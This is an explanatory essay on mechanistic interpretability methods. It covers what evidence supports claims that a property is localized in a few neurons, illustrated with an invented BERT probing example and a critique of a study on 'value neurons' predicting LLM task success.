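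In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose that authors say in the abstract whether their claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails. For a probe followed by ablation (switching neurons off), one assumption is that ablation removes everything the network encodes about the property, leaving no copies in other neurons.

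Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers had a section on such assumptions. This is weak evidence, because their coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details. A smaller audit of ten hand-picked papers covered the main text and also found no such section, though six papers partly discussed their assumptions.

### What to state

A localization claim also depends on settings that a reader cannot infer from the result. The table lists these settings, with example entries from an imaginary study of grammatical number.

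| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Unit and layer | Hidden-state coordinates after layer 7 of BERT, at the noun's last token |
| Candidate neurons | All 768 |
| Examples | 3,000 nouns for ranking neurons, 2,000 for retraining, 2,000 for testing; no noun in two groups |
| Scaling | Each neuron standardized on the training nouns |
| Loss and penalty | Logistic loss averaged over examples, plus λ‖w‖₁ |
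| Choice of λ | Strongest of 20 values with validation error within one standard error of the lowest |
| Solver | Coordinate descent, run to convergence; "selected" means a nonzero weight |
| Neurons selected | 20 of 768 (2.6%); 12 to 41 at other values of λ with similar accuracy |
| Accuracy after retraining | 95% on the 20 neurons, 97% on the full layer |
| Random sets | 30 sets of 20 neurons: average 88%, range 82 to 92% |
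| Control task | 58% on the 20 neurons |
| Refits | 50 random halves of the data: average Jaccard overlap 0.55 |
| Opposing penalty | L2 probe: 97% accurate, effective number of neurons 190, 9 of its top 20 also in the L1 set |

These invented results would support the claim that 20 neurons suffice to predict number fairly well, but not that number is concentrated in those 20, because an equally good probe spreads its weight over many more neurons.

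Reports should give the number of neurons as well as the percentage, because the percentage depends on how many neurons the researcher searched. Twenty neurons are 2.6 percent of one BERT layer but only 0.2 percent of the 9,984 neurons in all its layers. Pooling more layers can therefore make a property look more localized.

Accuracy also needs a comparison. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends two controls: a task with random labels, and the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the groups. For grammatical number, the second could be a classifier that uses only the noun's spelling. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) shows why the comparison matters. A probe could identify which benchmark a question came from, but a matched probe on the prompt did nearly as well.

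Refits should use different data, not only a different random seed, because an L1 probe's solution is usually unique, in which case the seed makes no difference. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that small changes in data or settings can also produce very different circuits, and recommends routinely reporting stability measures.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

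Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims by the evidence they need. If a probe predicts from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, one can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, one can report that effect for the conditions tested, but not claim that this is *the* refusal mechanism.

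The next table does the same for localization. X is the property and k the number of neurons.

| Meaning of "localized" | Evidence needed | Sentence it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | A probe retrained on the k neurons comes within a stated tolerance of the full layer on new data and beats the controls | "k neurons chosen by an L1 probe suffice to predict X on this dataset." |
| Better than most sets | The same, and retrained probes on random sets of k neurons do clearly worse | "These k neurons predict X better than nearly all random sets of the same size." |
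| Concentrated weights | The effective number of neurons stays similar under L1, L2 and elastic-net penalties at similar accuracy | "Accurate linear probes put most of their weight on about k neurons, whichever penalty they use." |
| Unique | The set is stable over refits, and after its removal the best remaining k neurons do clearly worse | "We found no other k neurons that predict X as well." |
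| Used by the network | Changing the neurons affects behaviour related to X more than matched controls do, and has little effect on other tasks | "Changing these neurons changes the model's behaviour on X under the conditions tested." |
| Used, and no others | Replacing all other candidate neurons with their averages preserves the behaviour, and replacing these k removes it | "On these inputs, the network relies on these neurons and no others among those we tested." |
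| Monosemantic | On broad text, the neurons are active almost only when X is present, at weak as well as strong activations | "In ordinary text, these neurons respond almost only to X." |

The claim in one row does not necessarily imply the claims in the rows above it. For example, a network may use neurons that are far from unique.

The claim "used, and no others" needs two kinds of evidence, and a circuit can provide one without the other. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) searched for small circuits behind 16 next-word predictions. With 20 neurons, 14 of the circuits reproduced the model's prediction almost fully. But removing the circuit cut the predicted word's probability at least fivefold in only 11 cases. For some words, other neurons could support the same prediction.

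A large effect does not show that neurons have a specific role either. According to *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), switching off as few as three neurons can make a language model fail on every kind of task. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* used a better control, comparing a small set of MLP units with a larger set whose ablation did similar damage to the model's general ability to predict text. Ablating the small set harmed grammar much more, while ablating the larger set did more harm on other tasks, so general damage cannot easily explain both results.

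### A reward subsystem in under 1 percent of neurons?

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) claims that fewer than 1 percent of neurons (coordinates of the hidden state) are enough to predict whether a model will succeed at a task. The paper calls these "value neurons", after brain cells that encode expected reward. It also claims that a second group, "dopamine neurons", tracks reasoning steps that unexpectedly raise or lower the chance of success.

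To find value neurons, the team proceeded as follows:

1. Have the model answer questions, and score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
2. Train a probe on one layer's hidden state to predict the score at each token. Training pulls each prediction toward the next one, and the last prediction toward the actual score.
3. Rank the coordinates by the sum of the absolute weights that connect each one to the probe's hidden layer of 1,024 units.
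4. Set the lowest-ranked coordinates to zero, without retraining, and measure the probe's AUC at the end of the question, before the model starts to answer.

In layers 2 to 4 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, the AUC hardly fell even when only the top 1 percent of coordinates remained.

An L1 penalty cannot explain this, because the probe had none. The only explicit penalty was weight decay, which at the listed settings shrinks each weight by one part in a million per step. Training on 80 percent of MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, would take 10,000 steps and shrink a weight by about 1 percent. The probe is therefore almost unregularized. Keeping its accuracy after masking, without retraining, is also a demanding test, because masking usually understates what the remaining neurons can do.

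#### What the prediction results leave open

Xu and colleagues do not report the AUC of probes retrained on a random 1 percent of coordinates, so we can't tell whether many other sets of that size would do as well. They describe standardizing activations for the dopamine probe but not for the value probe, so the value probe may depend mostly on a few coordinates with large values. The 1 percent figure, about 51 of 5,120 coordinates, is also the smallest size on their list of settings, and the researchers chose it in advance, as in the grammaticality study.

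Their theoretical reason to expect sparsity is that a single number, the estimated chance of success, is enough to predict whether an answer is right or wrong. But that number could be a weighted sum of every coordinate.

Value neurons are modest predictors. Across four models and two benchmarks, they had an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length and 0.60 for a linear probe on the full hidden state. In the smallest model, question length did better than value neurons on both benchmarks, so part of the signal may be how hard a question looks. The averages also don't show that a sparse probe predicts better than a dense one, because the linear probe had no hidden layer and the value probe's score came from its best pruning level.

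#### What the interventions add

The team also took a 7-billion-parameter model and set the top 1 percent of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time. The table gives the model's accuracy on MATH500 after each change, compared with 75.2 percent before. For the last column, the team ranked neurons with Wanda, which combines the size of weights and activations.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Neurons for predicting the next token | Wanda |
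|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 73.4 |

These effects are far larger than any from switching off hallucination neurons. In layer 2, accuracy also fell by 40.2 points on GSM8K, another maths benchmark, and by 16.0 points on ARC, which tests science questions. It rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 on another. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons are specific to reward.

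Answer length is another possible explanation. A solution to a maths problem may be hundreds of tokens long, and small errors can build up, whereas a factual answer needs only a few words. Long answers that require little reasoning would make a better comparison. Even a loss confined to reasoning would not show that the model uses an estimate of its own success, since the same coordinates may carry other information needed for reasoning.

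Large activations could also be involved. In layer 2, the team tested four other kinds of unusual coordinates or weights, and the largest drop on MATH500 was 9.4 points. This makes activation size a less likely explanation in that layer. They did not report these controls for layer 5, where the effect was greatest.

The selection of neurons is not arbitrary, since two models fine-tuned from the same base shared about 14 of the 36 neurons in their top 1 percent, an overlap of 0.24 where chance would give 0.005. But each probe used a single seed, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established whether probes trained on different sets of answers would select the same neurons. They call the interventions preliminary in the body of the paper, but write in the conclusion that the interventions "confirm" a specific tie to reward.

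The evidence for dopamine neurons is weaker. In the 7B model, the probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.28 with the estimated change in the chance of success, counting only steps that changed that chance by more than 0.3. Including changes down to 0.1 lowered the correlation to 0.15. Using the probe to choose between candidate reasoning steps raised accuracy to 72.3 percent, from 66.1 percent with random choices. But there is no mention of removing coordinates in the description of that experiment, so the result is little evidence about sparsity.

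The strongest statement that the results on value neurons support is something like this:

In layers 2 to 4 of the 14B model, a nonlinear probe predicts the model's success on a problem about as well from the 1 percent of hidden-state coordinates with the largest probe weights (about 51 of 5,120) as from all of them. In the 7B model, zeroing coordinates chosen the same way in one early layer lowers maths accuracy far more than zeroing random ones.

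To say that reward information is concentrated in these neurons, the team would need to show that random sets do clearly worse and that the best remaining neurons cannot replace the selected ones. Calling them a reward subsystem would also require a control that damages the model's general ability equally.

### When a sparse probe is the right tool

Some uses of a sparse probe do not depend on how the network encodes the property. A monitor, for example, only has to predict well on the text it runs on. Reading fewer neurons saves little if they all come from one hidden state, because a weighted sum of a few thousand numbers takes almost no compute compared with running the model. It saves more when the probe draws on every MLP layer. Storing the activations of all 348,160 MLP neurons in Gemma 3 4B takes about 0.7 megabytes per token at two bytes each, while storing ten takes 20 bytes.

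A sparse probe is also a reasonable way to pick candidates for intervention, since testing every neuron may take too much compute. *NeST* (2026) uses probes to select "safety neurons" for further training. The selected sets had an average Jaccard overlap of 77 percent between random seeds, so two sets of equal size would share about 87 percent of their neurons. Stability makes neurons better candidates, but researchers still have to intervene on them to show that they matter. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, found learned features that reappeared across training runs. Removing them did not have a detectably more specific effect on a maths task than removing random features of similar magnitude.

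A researcher may also have good reason to assume sparsity from the start. Circuit experiments suggest that some behaviours depend on relatively few MLP units, and if that is true of the property being probed, an L1 probe can learn it from fewer examples than an L2 probe. The report should then present sparsity as an assumption: "Assuming that few units carry X, these are the best candidates." Comparing the two probes on new data partly tests this assumption. If both are well tuned and the L1 probe predicts clearly better, the assumption fits the data. If the L2 probe predicts better, the L1 probe may still be useful, but the short list of units it selects is not evidence that the code is sparse.

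### How much to ask of a study

Every method has a bias, even a probe without a penalty, so there is no neutral probe to check the others against. This is a reason to use at least two methods with opposing biases, because a conclusion that both support is less likely to result from the bias of either one.

The amount of work involved is a more serious objection. Joshi and colleagues note that interventions require many experiments and often human annotation of the outputs. Lan and colleagues think a young field benefits from free-form exploration. They want guidelines to set only minimal requirements, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Lin and Liu acknowledge that statements of assumptions could become boilerplate.

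However, the amount of work depends on the claim. Stating the settings takes a paragraph. Once the activations are stored, fitting an L2 probe and a few dozen probes on small random sets usually takes minutes. Researchers doing an exploratory study could reasonably stop there and claim only that the neurons they found suffice for prediction. Calling them "the neurons for X" requires removal and repeated refitting, and claiming that the model uses them requires matched interventions. If these tests are too much work, researchers can make the weaker claim and leave the stronger one as a hypothesis.
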